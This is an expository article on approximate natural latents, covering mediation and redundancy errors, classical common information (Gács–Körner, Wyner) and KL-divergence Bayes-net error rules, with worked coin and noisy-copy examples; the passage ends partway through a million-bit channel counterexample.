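# Approximate Mediation and Redundancy Conditions for Latent Variables: KL-Divergence and Conditional-Mutual-Information Forms

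## Latent variables, mediation and redundancy

A latent variable is a quantity that appears in a statistical model but not in the data the model describes. Intelligence is the standard example in psychology. Nobody measures it directly, but a model that includes it can account for the correlation between people's scores on different tests. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* also treats everyday objects as latent variables, because the senses supply only patches of colour and pressure, from which an observer infers an object such as a ball. The variables in the data are called observables. They are usually written X1, X2 and so on, and the latent variable is written Λ.

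Very different latents can explain the same observables equally well. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) single out one kind by two conditions, mediation and redundancy, and show that any other latent that explains the same observables must contain the one that meets both. Real data almost never meet the two conditions exactly, so much of the subject concerns how to measure the deviation and which theorems still hold despite it.

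A coin of unknown bias illustrates both conditions. Someone flips it 1000 times, then another 1000 times. The two batches of flips are the observables X1 and X2, and the coin's probability of heads is the latent. The batches are correlated, since 700 heads in the first is good reason to expect about 700 in the second. The latent satisfies mediation because a person who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. It satisfies redundancy approximately because either batch alone gives a good estimate of the bias, and both together give one that is only slightly better.

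### The exact conditions

Mediation means that the observables are independent given the latent:

P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ]

Redundancy means that each observable alone supports the same beliefs about the latent as the two together:

P[Λ | X1, X2] = P[Λ | X1] = P[Λ | X2]

A latent that satisfies the first equation is a mediator, one that satisfies the second is a redund, and one that satisfies both is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper uses a stricter, deterministic form of redundancy, in which Λ must be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, so a latent that contains pure noise fails the condition.

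*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* distinguishes the two this way: a mediator contains essentially all the information that the observables have in common, while a redund contains only such information. A mediator can also contain information they don't share. For example, the bias together with a full record of the first batch still makes the two batches independent. A redund can leave out some of what they share, like the single bit that records whether the coin favours heads.

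*Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post that set out the theory, defines a latent over X as a conditional distribution P[Λ | X], a rule for drawing a value of Λ given the values of the observables. A latent therefore need not be a physical thing. For the coin, the rule takes the flips and draws a bias from its posterior distribution. A claim that a latent with some property exists is a claim that a rule with that property exists, and two people who agree about P[X1, X2] can still attach different rules to it.

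### Measuring information in bits

A few quantities from information theory measure how badly a latent fails a condition. We will illustrate them with a small example called the noisy-copy pair. Let X1 be a fair bit, and let X2 be a copy of X1 that noise flips with probability q = 0.1. The outcomes 00 and 11 then have probability 0.45 each, and 01 and 10 have probability 0.05 each.

The entropy H(X) is the average of −log2 P[X], which is the average number of bits needed to specify X. A fair bit has an entropy of 1 bit, so H(X1) = 1.

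The conditional entropy H(X1 | X2) is the average number of bits still needed for X1 once X2 is known. Whatever value X2 has, X1 agrees with it with probability 0.9, so

H(X1 | X2) = −0.9 log2 0.9 − 0.1 log2 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

Mutual information is the reduction in entropy that one variable brings about in the other, and it comes out the same in both directions:

I(X1; X2) = H(X1) − H(X1 | X2) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

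Ten percent noise thus removes nearly half of the shared bit, which is more than most people would guess.

Conditional mutual information, I(X1; X2 | Λ), measures how much information X1 and X2 share, on average, once Λ is known. It can exceed the unconditional mutual information. For example, two independent fair coin flips share 0 bits, but they share 1 bit once it is known whether they match, because either flip then reveals the other.

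The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution P to a reference distribution Q is the average, under P, of log2(P/Q). It is zero only if the two are equal, and it is not symmetric. For example, the divergence from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time to a fair coin is 0.531 bits, but 0.737 bits in the other direction.

A Bayes net is a graph whose arrows represent a factorisation of the joint probability into one factor per variable, each giving that variable's probability conditional on the variables with arrows into it. The graph with arrows from Λ to X1 and from Λ to X2 represents P[Λ] · P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ], which is the mediation condition. If Λ is a constant, this factorisation replaces the noisy-copy pair with two independent fair bits, so each outcome has probability 0.25. The KL divergence from the true distribution to this one is 0.531 bits, which equals I(X1; X2)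 because mutual information is the divergence from the joint distribution to the product of its marginals.

In conditional-mutual-information form, mediation holds exactly when I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0, and redundancy holds exactly when I(Λ; X1 | X2) and I(Λ; X2 | X1) are both zero. Positive values serve as errors. The mediation error is the dependence that remains between the observables after conditioning on the latent. Each redundancy error is the information one observable adds about the latent when the other is already known.

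### Three latents for the noisy copy

Three simple candidates show how the conditions pull against each other.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error from X1 alone | Redundancy error from X2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| An independent fair coin | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |

The constant is a perfect redund because its value is already known. Conditioning on it leaves all 0.531 bits of dependence between X1 and X2. The copy of X1 is a perfect mediator because, once X1 is known, X2 gives no further information about it. But knowing only X2 leaves H(X1 | X2) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about this latent.

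The independent coin has the same errors as the constant, even though its value can't be determined from X1 or X2. The conditional-mutual-information form of redundancy measures only how much information about Λ one observable adds to the other, which is zero here because even the two together carry no information about the coin. The deterministic form, which measures H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2), gives the coin an error of one bit for each observable. *Natural Latents: The Math* has a similar case, a latent that combines the bias of a die with an unrelated coin flip. This latent carries the same information about the rolls as the bias alone.

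Alfred Harwood observes in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that the constant and the copy are available for any pair of observables. The largest error of the best latent therefore never exceeds the smallest of I(X1; X2), H(X1 | X2) and H(X2 | X1), even in the deterministic form. For the noisy-copy pair, this bound is 0.469 bits. That is close to the maximum for this family of pairs, which is half a bit at q of about 0.11, because less noise reduces the copy's error and more noise reduces the constant's.

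A good latent can exist even when the upper bound on the error is high. A commenter on Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* gave the example of two strings of 2k random bits that agree on their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The constant and the copy both have an error of k bits, which can be arbitrarily large. Yet the shared first half is an exact natural latent, because each string contains it and the strings are independent given it.

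### Why anyone wants both conditions

The motivation is translation between agents. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* imagines Alice, who models a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and Bob, who models the same numbers with a big, messy neural network. They would offer the same odds on any bet about the numbers, but the insides of their models need not correspond. Wentworth and Lorell connect this difficulty with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularised the point that theories with identical predictions can have radically different internal structures.

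Wentworth and Lorell then ask when Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, if she knows only that both latents are mediators. She can do so exactly when hers is natural. X1 is trivially a mediator between X1 and X2, and so is X2, so Bob's latent could be either one. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which is the redundancy condition. The converse follows from a theorem that any mediator determines any redund, roughly because information present in both observables can pass between them only through the mediator.

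Suppose a researcher studying the inside of Bob's network finds a set of activations (the intermediate values that the network computes) that mediates between the first 100 numbers and the next 100. Those activations must then approximately encode the bias of Alice's die, whatever else they encode. If either block of 100 numbers alone is also enough to estimate the activations well, they encode the bias and almost nothing else about the numbers.

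The guarantee requires that Bob have a latent that mediates between the same two observables and that a natural latent exist for Alice. The agents may disagree about the rest of the world, but they must make the same predictions about X1 and X2. The guarantee is much more sensitive to errors in this agreement than to errors in mediation and redundancy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, one participant conceded in a reply that the theorems do not always hold when the agents agree only approximately on the observables.

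### Why the conditions hold only approximately

Those errors are unavoidable, as the noisy-copy pair shows. Exact redundancy requires P[Λ | X1 = a] = P[Λ | X2 = b] for every combination (a, b) that can occur, and in this pair all four can. The equalities for 00, 10 and 01 are enough to make all four conditional distributions of Λ the same. Λ is then independent of both observables, so it explains none of their dependence.

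That argument did not depend on the size of q. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* takes a fair bit and a perfect copy of it, then replaces the copy with a fresh random bit with probability 0.01. The pair still shares 0.955 bits but no longer has an exact natural latent. An exact theory would therefore be useless for nearly all noisy data.

The coin with two long batches is about as favourable a case as one could design, and its bias is an exact mediator. Even so, the redundancy error settles at about half a bit however long the batches become. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives this result for runs of a biased die. A second batch doubles the sample and so halves the variance of the estimate, which gives ½ log2 2 = 0.5 bits of information about the bias, no matter how precise the estimate already was.

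A coarser latent does better on redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of whether the first batch has more heads or more tails, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Given the second batch, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority remain on average. Most of this comes from coins with a bias close to one half, for which either majority is almost equally likely. But the majority is a poor mediator, because two batches of 1000 flips share about 3.9 bits of information and knowing the majority removes less than one bit.

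Small errors can also mislead when X1 and X2 share little information, so an error in bits needs to be compared with I(X1; X2). *Natural Latents: The Math* gives two single flips of a coin of unknown bias as a case with no good natural latent, because one flip gives so little information about the bias. With the same uniform prior, the two flips share only 0.082 bits, so even a constant has a mediation error of 0.082 bits. The bias itself has a redundancy error of 0.197 bits on each side, more than twice the information the flips share.

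When every latent has some error, which one is best depends on how error is measured. For example, another latent Λ for the noisy-copy pair reveals X1 if a fair coin lands heads and is blank if it lands tails. It acts as the copy of X1 half the time and as the constant the other half, so its mediation error is 0.266 bits and its only nonzero redundancy error is 0.235 bits. Its largest single error is smaller than that of the copy of X1 (0.266 against 0.469 bits), but the sum of its errors is larger (0.500 against 0.469 bits). It is also much worse than the copy in the deterministic form, where H(Λ | X1) is 1 bit and H(Λ | X2) is 1.23 bits, because the coin adds 1 bit of noise to each.

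Such choices can determine whether a theorem holds. In August 2026, David Lorell announced in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* a computer-checked bound on the sum of the errors. One reader hoped for a version that would instead keep the mediation error within a fixed cap. A reply quoting the language model Claude Opus 5 refuted that version using this same latent, but with a biased coin.

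## Common information in the 1970s and the exact case

Information theorists studied the two conditions separately in the 1970s, when they asked how much two correlated variables have in common. Péter Gács and János Körner (1973) measured this by the largest variable that can be computed from X1 alone and also from X2 alone, which corresponds to the largest exact redund. Aaron Wyner (1975) measured it by the least information a variable must carry about X1 and X2 to make them conditionally independent, which corresponds to the smallest exact mediator.

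Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, give definitions equivalent to these:

C_GK = the maximum of H(K), over all K with K = f(X1) = g(X2) for some functions f and g

C_W = the minimum of I(Λ; X1, X2), over all Λ with I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0

Mutual information always lies between them: C_GK ≤ I(X1; X2) ≤ C_W. The first inequality holds because anything both people can compute is part of what the variables share, and the second because a mediator must carry at least the information that X1 and X2 give about each other. The three quantities usually differ, but all equal k bits for two strings that agree on their first k bits and are otherwise independent.

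### The connected components

When the variables have finitely many values, the largest shared variable has a simple construction. Take this joint distribution:

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = a | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = b | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| X1 = c | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

1. Draw a dot for each value of X1 and each value of X2, which makes six dots.
2. Draw a line between two dots if those values occur together with positive probability. The lines here are a–1, b–1, b–2 and c–3.
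3. Group the dots that a path of lines connects. The groups are the graph's connected components, here {a, b, 1, 2} and {c, 3}. The values a and 2 never occur together, but they belong to the same component because a path runs from a through 1 and b to 2.
4. Let K be the label of the component that contains the observed values.

Either X1 or X2 alone determines the component, because values that occur together always lie in the same component. The two components have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, so K has an entropy of 0.811 bits.

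No shared variable can make finer distinctions than K. If f(X1) always equals g(X2), then f(a) = g(1) because a and 1 can occur together, and g(1) = f(b) = g(2) for the same reason. The shared variable therefore has a single value on each component, so C_GK = H(K). In this example X1 and X2 have 1 bit of mutual information, so 0.189 bits of it don't correspond to anything both people can compute.

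Gács and Körner proved in *Common Information Is Far Less Than Mutual Information* that seeing many draws and allowing a small probability of disagreement does not increase the common information per draw. Suppose one person sees a long sequence of independent draws of X1 and the other sees the matching draws of X2. Each computes an answer from the whole sequence, and the probability that their answers differ must tend to zero as the sequence grows. The entropy of the answer, per draw, still cannot exceed H(K) in the limit.

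### Every exact redund depends only on the label

The definition of C_GK covers only variables that are functions of X1 and of X2. A redund in the stochastic sense can also contain noise, but Yu and Tan show that the same walk along the lines works for it. Each dot is now labeled with the distribution of Λ given that dot's value. As with the noisy-copy pair, exact redundancy makes the distributions at the two ends of every line equal, so all dots in a component have the same distribution. In the example, a, 1, b and 2 share one distribution of Λ, while c and 3 share another. The observables therefore give no further information about Λ once K is known.

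The label K is thus the largest exact redund, in the sense that any other exact redund Λ contains only information about K, plus possibly noise unrelated to the observables. That noise can make H(Λ) larger than H(K), but I(Λ; X1, X2) is never larger than H(K).

The double Markov lemma is the same fact in information-theoretic form:

If I(Λ; X1 | X2) = 0 and I(Λ; X2 | X1) = 0, then I(Λ; X1, X2 | K) = 0.

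The name comes from the two assumptions, each of which makes the three variables a Markov chain, one with X2 in the middle and the other with X1. The lemma appears as an exercise in Imre Csiszár and Körner's textbook on information theory. In *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, Boege (2025) notes that statisticians, information theorists and algebraists developed the underlying idea independently. Boege also describes the most important special case, in which the graph has only one component. K is then a constant, so every exact redund is independent of the observables.

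All of this relies on exact equality. If the distributions at the ends of each line were only close, small differences could add up along a path, so the argument doesn't show whether a largest approximate redund always exists.

### Wyner's cheapest mediator

Wyner considered two separate machines producing a long sequence of pairs that looks like independent draws from P[X1, X2]. One machine produces the X1 values and the other the X2 values. Each has its own source of randomness, and both receive the same string of random bits. Wyner proved that the string needs C_W bits per pair. The machines have no other connection, so their outputs are independent given the string, which makes the string a mediator.

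The minimum is hard to compute for most distributions, but Wyner found it for the noisy-copy pair. The best mediator, W, is a fair bit, and X1 and X2 are separate noisy copies of it, each flipped with probability a. They differ when exactly one of them has flipped, so 2a(1 − a) must equal q. For q = 0.1 this gives a = (1 − √0.8)/2 = 0.0528. Writing h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, Wyner's formula is

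C_W = 1 + h(q) − 2h(a) = 1 + 0.469 − 2 × 0.298 = 0.873 bits

The first two terms sum to the joint entropy of X1 and X2. The last is the entropy that remains in X1 and X2 once W is known, which comes only from the two independent flips.

W can also be generated from X1 and X2. It takes their common value 99.7% of the time when they agree and is set by a fair coin flip when they disagree. W has a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of 0.171 bits on each side, whereas the copy of X1 has redundancy errors of 0 and 0.469 bits. The total redundancy error for W, 0.342 bits, equals C_W − I(X1; X2). *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (2012) contains the general result that C_W equals the mutual information plus the smallest total redundancy error of any exact mediator.

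A network that Robert Gray and Wyner studied gives these errors a concrete meaning. A sender who knows long sequences of both variables broadcasts one message to two receivers and sends each a private message. One receiver must recover X1 and the other X2. Wyner's quantity is the smallest broadcast, in bits per pair, for which the three messages together are no longer than the joint entropy. *The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* (2014) credits Rudolf Ahlswede and Körner with the matching description of C_GK as the largest broadcast for which neither receiver gets more bits than the entropy of the variable it needs.

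For the noisy-copy pair, Wyner's solution broadcasts 0.873 bits and sends 0.298 bits privately to each receiver. The total is 1.469 bits, the minimum possible. But each receiver gets 1.171 bits to recover a variable with 1 bit of entropy. The surplus of 0.171 bits is the redundancy error.

W carries the fewest bits about the observables of any mediator, but other mediators need not contain all the information in W. For example, X1 is an exact mediator, yet knowing X1 leaves 0.298 bits of uncertainty about W. Wyner's latent therefore doesn't, in general, give Alice the guarantee she needs for translation.

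### When an exact natural latent exists

An exact natural latent must satisfy both conditions, and the component label shows when this is possible. Suppose Λ is an exact natural latent, possibly with noise.

Because Λ is a mediator, X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. K is a function of X1 and also a function of X2, so given Λ it is independent of itself and must be constant. Λ therefore determines K. Because Λ is also a redund, the double Markov lemma applies, and Λ gives no information about the observables beyond K. X1 and X2 therefore have the same distribution given Λ as given K, so they are also independent given K, and K is a mediator.

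The converse is immediate, since K is always a redund. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if

I(X1; X2 | K) = 0

Wentworth and Lorell describe the same condition as independence given the value of a deterministic constraint between the observables. The argument also shows that whenever a stochastic exact natural latent exists, K is a deterministic one. For example, if two strings share their first half, that half together with an unrelated coin flip is a stochastic natural latent, and dropping the coin flip leaves a deterministic one.

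The distribution in the table fails the test. Within the component {a, b, 1, 2}, learning that X1 = a rules out X2 = 2, so some dependence, the missing 0.189 bits, remains after K is known. If the four combinations of a or b with 1 or 2 each had probability 3/16 instead, X1 and X2 would be independent within each component, and K would be an exact natural latent.

In the 1970s terms, the test is whether C_GK, mutual information and C_W are equal. Mutual information is H(K) + I(X1; X2 | K), so C_GK equals it exactly when the second term is zero. Yu and Tan prove that C_W equals mutual information under the same condition. The exact deterministic definition of a natural latent appeared earlier under another name in *Tension Bounds for Information Complexity* (2014), which defines a variable Q that "perfectly resolves" a pair if I(X; Y | Q), H(Q | X) and H(Q | Y) are all zero.

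### What a little noise does

C_GK depends heavily on which combinations are impossible. In the table above, moving a probability of 0.001 from cell (c, 3) to (c, 1) adds a line between the two components, so the label becomes constant. C_GK then falls from 0.811 bits to zero, although the variables are almost as strongly related as before.

In the noisy-copy pair, every combination is possible for any q strictly between 0 and 1, so there is only one component.

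| q | C_GK | I(X1; X2) | C_W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states that Wyner's quantity, unlike Gács and Körner's, changes continuously with the distribution. At q = 0.01, Wyner's mediator has a redundancy error of only 0.035 bits on each side, so a fairly good approximate natural latent exists even though C_GK is zero.

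Weak noise can still leave C_W well above the mutual information. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the difference is log2(1 + ρ) bits. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* points out that this approaches 1 bit as ρ approaches 1. So even when the two variables are nearly identical, an exact mediator has a total redundancy error of almost 1 bit.

### Relaxed versions

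Since C_GK is zero for most noisy data, later researchers proposed several ways to weaken the classical definitions.

One way to relax the definition is to let the two people disagree sometimes. Each computes a single bit from a long sequence of draws, with a limit on how often it may be 1, and the problem is to find the highest probability that the two bits match. Yu and Tan connect this problem with maximal correlation, the largest correlation between a function of X1 and a function of X2. C_GK is positive exactly when the maximal correlation is 1. The maximal correlation is 0.8 for the noisy-copy pair with q = 0.1, and longer sequences don't raise it. Two fair bits with a correlation of 0.8 match 90% of the time, so a million draws are no more useful than the first for agreeing on a fair bit. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, by Kleinman, Achille and colleagues,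 relaxes the same definition in a form that a neural network can estimate from samples.

Michael Gastpar and Erixhen Sula relaxed Wyner's definition by allowing some dependence to remain:

C_W(δ) = the minimum of I(Λ; X1, X2), over all Λ with I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ δ

At δ = 0 this is Wyner's quantity, and it falls to zero once δ reaches I(X1; X2), because a constant then suffices. Other variants keep mediation exact and change how closely the simulated pairs must match the true distribution. Wyner required the KL divergence per pair to tend to zero. The Rényi common information replaces KL divergence with other Rényi divergences. The exact common information requires an exact match but allows the shared string to vary in length, and it can exceed C_W for noisy-copy pairs. These variants are relevant to simulation but don't measure how nearly a latent satisfies mediation and redundancy.

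The tension region comes closest to the later theory, because it keeps all three errors. It is the set of triples (r1, r2, r3) for which some Λ satisfies

I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ r1, I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ r2 and I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ r3

An exact stochastic natural latent exists when the region contains (0, 0, 0). C_GK and C_W each determine part of the region's boundary. The smallest mediation error possible with no redundancy error is I(X1; X2) − C_GK, which is 0.531 bits for the noisy-copy pair. The smallest total redundancy error possible with no mediation error is C_W − I(X1; X2), which is 0.342 bits for the same pair.

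Latents between these extremes can have more balanced errors. If Λ reveals Wyner's W with probability 0.76 and is blank otherwise, all three of its errors are about 0.129 bits, less than half the largest error of the latent that reveals X1 with probability 0.5.

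## Errors as KL divergence from a Bayes net, 2023 to 2024

The tension region shows which combinations of errors are possible for a given pair of observables. Proving a theorem about latents also requires a way to bound the error in the conclusion using the errors in the assumptions. In late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell began to do this with Bayes nets. They write each condition as a graph, measure its error as a KL divergence, and use a few rules to bound the error of any graph they derive from it.

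### The error of a graph

Wentworth and Lorell define the error for any distribution P over variables Y1, ..., Yn. The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows into it. P satisfies a graph to within ε if

D_KL( P[Y1, ..., Yn] || P[Y1 | parents of Y1] · ... · P[Yn | parents of Yn] ) ≤ ε

Every factor on the right is a conditional probability of P, so the graph error depends only on P and the graph. The error is zero when P factors exactly along the graph.

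Three graphs express the conditions for a natural latent:

- Mediation is X1 ← Λ → X2, as before.
- Redundancy from X1 alone is X2 → X1 → Λ, which stands for P[X2] · P[X1 | X2] · P[Λ | X1].
- Redundancy from X2 alone is X1 → X2 → Λ, which stands for P[X1] · P[X2 | X1] · P[Λ | X2].

The errors of these graphs equal the conditional mutual informations used so far. Take the noisy-copy pair, with a copy of X1 as the latent, and the graph X1 → X2 → Λ. The factorisation replaces the latent with a guess based on X2 alone, which agrees with X2 with probability 0.9. The true probability that all three bits are 0 is 0.45, and the factorisation gives 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. The true probability that X1 and Λ are 0 while X2 is 1 is 0.05, and the factorisation gives 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The log-ratios are 0.152 and 3.322 bits. X1 and X2 agree 90% of the time, so the graph error is

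0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

This is H(X1 | X2), the redundancy error found earlier for this latent.

The arrows don't stand for causes. A coin's bias influences its flips and not the reverse, yet X1 → X2 → Λ is still a valid statement about the bias. A graph's arrows also aren't all necessarily needed, since completely independent variables satisfy every graph.

### Rules for combining errors

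The rules all rest on the fact that a graph error splits into one term per variable. List the variables in an order in which every arrow points forward. Then

graph error = the sum over i of the average of D_KL( P[Yi | all earlier variables] || P[Yi | parents of Yi] )

Each term is the information that the earlier variables add about Yi once its parents are known. No term can be negative.

**The Frankenstein rule** combines two graphs over the same variables. The new graph can take each variable's incoming arrows from either old graph, provided that a single ordering of the variables is consistent with the arrows in both. If the old errors are at most ε1 and ε2, the new error is at most ε1 + ε2, because every term in the new error's sum appears in one of the old sums and the unused terms are not negative. The rule extends to any number of graphs.

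Adding the full errors of several graphs can overstate the error of a graph built from them. Suppose three variables are copies of one fair bit, and each variable has a graph that isolates it and joins the other two with an arrow. Each graph has an error of 1 bit, because the isolated variable shares 1 bit with the others. Taking each variable's arrows from the graph that isolates it gives a graph with no arrows. The rule adds the three errors and so bounds the new graph's error by 3 bits, but the actual error is 2 bits, the entropy of three independent fair bits minus the entropy of one. Adding only the terms that the new graph uses gives exactly 2 bits.

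**Factorisation transfer** is the result that if Q factors exactly along a graph and D_KL(P || Q) ≤ ε, then P satisfies the graph to within ε. For example, suppose the real rolls of a die, with distribution P, are slightly biased and correlated, while under Q the rolls are fair and independent. If D_KL(P || Q) is 0.01 bits, the real rolls are independent to within 0.01 bits.

The proof splits D_KL(P || Q) into one term per variable. Each term is the sum of two divergences, one from ignoring earlier variables that are not parents and one from using Q's conditional probabilities instead of P's. The divergences of the first kind add up to the graph error. Those of the second kind are never negative, so the graph error is at most D_KL(P || Q) and the transfer adds nothing to ε. It also follows that no distribution that factors along the graph is closer to P than P's own factorisation.

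Under the **bookkeeping rule**, if every distribution that factors along one graph also factors along a second, then P's error on the second graph is no larger than its error on the first. To prove this, let Q be P's factorisation along the first graph. Q also factors along the second, so the result follows from factorisation transfer.

Under this rule, adding an arrow doesn't increase the error as long as it creates no loop, and neither does reversing all the arrows of a chain. But reversing arrows in other graphs can increase it. For example, if X1 and X2 are independent fair coin flips and Λ records whether they match, the error is 0 for X1 → Λ ← X2 and 1 bit for X1 ← Λ → X2.

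### The theorem of December 2023

*Natural Latents: The Math* uses this kind of proof to compare two latents, Λ and Λ′. It has three assumptions:

1. Λ is a mediator between X1 and X2, with error at most ε1.
2. Λ′ is a redund in the stochastic sense, with error at most ε2 on each side.
3. X1 and X2 together mediate between Λ and Λ′, with error at most ε3.

The conclusion is the graph Λ′ → Λ → (X1, X2), with an error of at most

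2(ε1 + ε2 + ε3)

Λ′ adds almost no information about the observables once Λ is known. The factor of 2 appears because the proof combines the assumptions once for each observable and then merges the two results with the Frankenstein rule.

A small example shows why the third assumption is necessary. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, let Λ be an unrelated coin flip, and let Λ′ record whether the coin matches X1. Λ is an exact mediator because X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. Λ′ is an exact redund because on its own it carries no information about either bit. But Λ and Λ′ together determine X1, so the conclusion fails by 1 bit, as does the third assumption. Resampling either latent from its distribution given the observables, independently of the other latent, removes such side channels.

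For the two batches of 1000 coin flips, let Λ be the bias and Λ′ be the first batch's majority. The only nonzero error is the 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′ that remain given the second batch, so the bound is about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly. The true value is about 0.041 bits, so the bound is reasonably tight here.

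Suppose Λ is an approximate natural latent. Because Λ is a redund, every other mediator contains approximately all the information Λ conveys about the observables, a property Wentworth and Lorell call minimality. Λ is also a mediator, so it contains approximately all the information any other redund conveys about the observables, which they call maximality. Two natural latents therefore contain approximately the same information about the observables, though each may also contain its own unrelated noise.

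### Weak and strong redundancy

With more than two observables, there are several ways to require that part of the data suffices. *Natural Latents: The Math* uses weak redundancy, which requires the observables to give nearly the same information about the latent when any one of them is left out. For example, 999 rolls of a die give nearly the same estimate of its bias as 1000 rolls.

Even this condition excludes some latents that look harmless. Suppose the latent is the exact share of heads in 1000 coin flips instead of the coin's bias. The share and any 999 of the flips together determine the remaining flip. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the redundancy error is about 0.72 bits for each flip, compared with 0.0007 bits for the bias itself. The uncertainty that remains about the bias after 1000 flips is useful because it hides the last few digits of the share, which encode details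 of individual flips.

The drawback of weak redundancy is that its bound grows in proportion to the number of observables, n, if the individual errors stay the same. This is because the proof makes a separate graph for each observable and merges all n graphs with the Frankenstein rule.

In June 2024, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* switched to strong redundancy, in which any single observable must suffice. A bucket of water at equilibrium has this property, because a thermometer in any part of it gives the temperature of the whole, but most data lack it. The post's test case is a normally distributed quantity θ with standard deviation 1, measured 24 times with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. The measurements are exactly independent given θ, but the redundancy error depends greatly on how many of them one may use. The weak and strong errors below are from the post,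 and the middle row follows from the same formula, half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two remaining variances.

| Measurements available | Redundancy error for θ, in bits |
|---|---|
| 23 of 24 (weak redundancy) | 0.030 |
| 12 of 24 (two equal groups) | 0.493 |
| 1 of 24 (strong redundancy) | 2.139 |

The usual compromise is to group the observables into two or three chunks and require strong redundancy over the chunks. Two chunks are enough for the theorem. For example, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1000 die rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each, which they expect to give much better error bounds.

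Whether the bounds improve depends on the latent. For example, suppose a coin of unknown bias is flipped 2000 times and Λ′ records whether more than 1000 flips are heads. A missing flip matters only if the other 1999 contain exactly 1000 heads. This has probability 1/2000 and leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty, so the weak redundancy error is 0.0005 bits per flip. Multiplying by 2000 gives a bound of 1 bit, which is useless because Λ′ has only 1 bit of entropy. With two chunks of 1000 flips, each chunk leaves about 0.029 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits.

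Grouping doesn't help with a latent as precise as θ. The 24 weak errors sum to 0.73 bits, while the errors for two groups sum to 0.99 bits. As with the coin's bias, the error for each group stays near half a bit no matter how much data the group contains.

### Deterministic natural latents

The noise that the 2023 theorem allows can prevent translation. If two people each combine a coin's bias with their own unrelated noise, neither can compute the other's latent.

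*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, from July 2024, removes this problem by requiring each observable to nearly determine the latent. The graph for this condition contains the latent twice:

Λ ← X → Λ

Here X is a single observable, and the two copies of Λ always have the same value. Under the graph's factorisation, the copies are independent draws from P[Λ | X], which always agree only if X determines Λ.

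The error follows directly from the definition. In reality, the probability of the values x, λ and λ is P[x] · P[λ | x], because the second copy adds no new event. The factorisation gives P[x] · P[λ | x] · P[λ | x]. Their ratio is 1 / P[λ | x], so

graph error = the average of −log2 P[λ | x] = H(Λ | X)

The deterministic redundancy error is thus also a graph error, and the same rules apply to it.

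Another rule, **the dangly-bit lemma**, covers doubled variables. If X determines Y to within ε, and another graph that includes X holds to within ε′, then adding a copy of Y to that graph, with X as its only parent, gives a total error of at most ε + ε′. The extra error is I(Y; Z | X), where Z is the other variables in the graph. This is the information Z adds about Y once X is known, so it cannot exceed H(Y | X), the uncertainty about Y that remains.

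To prove that a mediator Λ determines a redund Λ′, add Λ′ to the mediation graph as a child of both observables, then ignore the observables. This shows that H(Λ′ | Λ) is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. The proof assumes only the mediation and redundancy conditions, and the mediation error appears only once in the bound.

Minimality and maximality become stronger as a result. Any other mediator now nearly determines the natural latent, including any part of it that is irrelevant to the observables, and the natural latent nearly determines every other deterministic redund. If two latents have errors of at most ε on all three conditions, each leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other. The natural latent is therefore approximately unique up to relabelling, which makes it a good candidate for the meaning of a shared word.

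However, fewer latents satisfy the deterministic conditions. A coin's bias is continuous, so its entropy given the flips is infinite unless it is rounded. With batches of 1000 flips and every bias equally likely, the bias rounded to the nearest tenth has about 0.33 bits of entropy given one batch and a mediation error of about 0.9 bits. Rounding to the nearest hundredth makes the mediation error almost zero but raises the entropy given one batch to 2.3 bits. The deterministic theory also loses the resampling construction, which adds noise by design.

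### The million-bit channel

All these bounds allow for errors in the conditions, but they assume that both agents assign the same probabilities to the observables. Wentworth had hoped that a small disagreement about those probabilities would do only proportionate damage. In June 2024 he published a counterexample, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

In one example, a channel has an input X1 and an output X2, each a million bits long. If the channel works, the input is random and the output is a perfect copy of it. If the channel is broken, the output is random and unrelated to the input. Alice assigns probability 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken. Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

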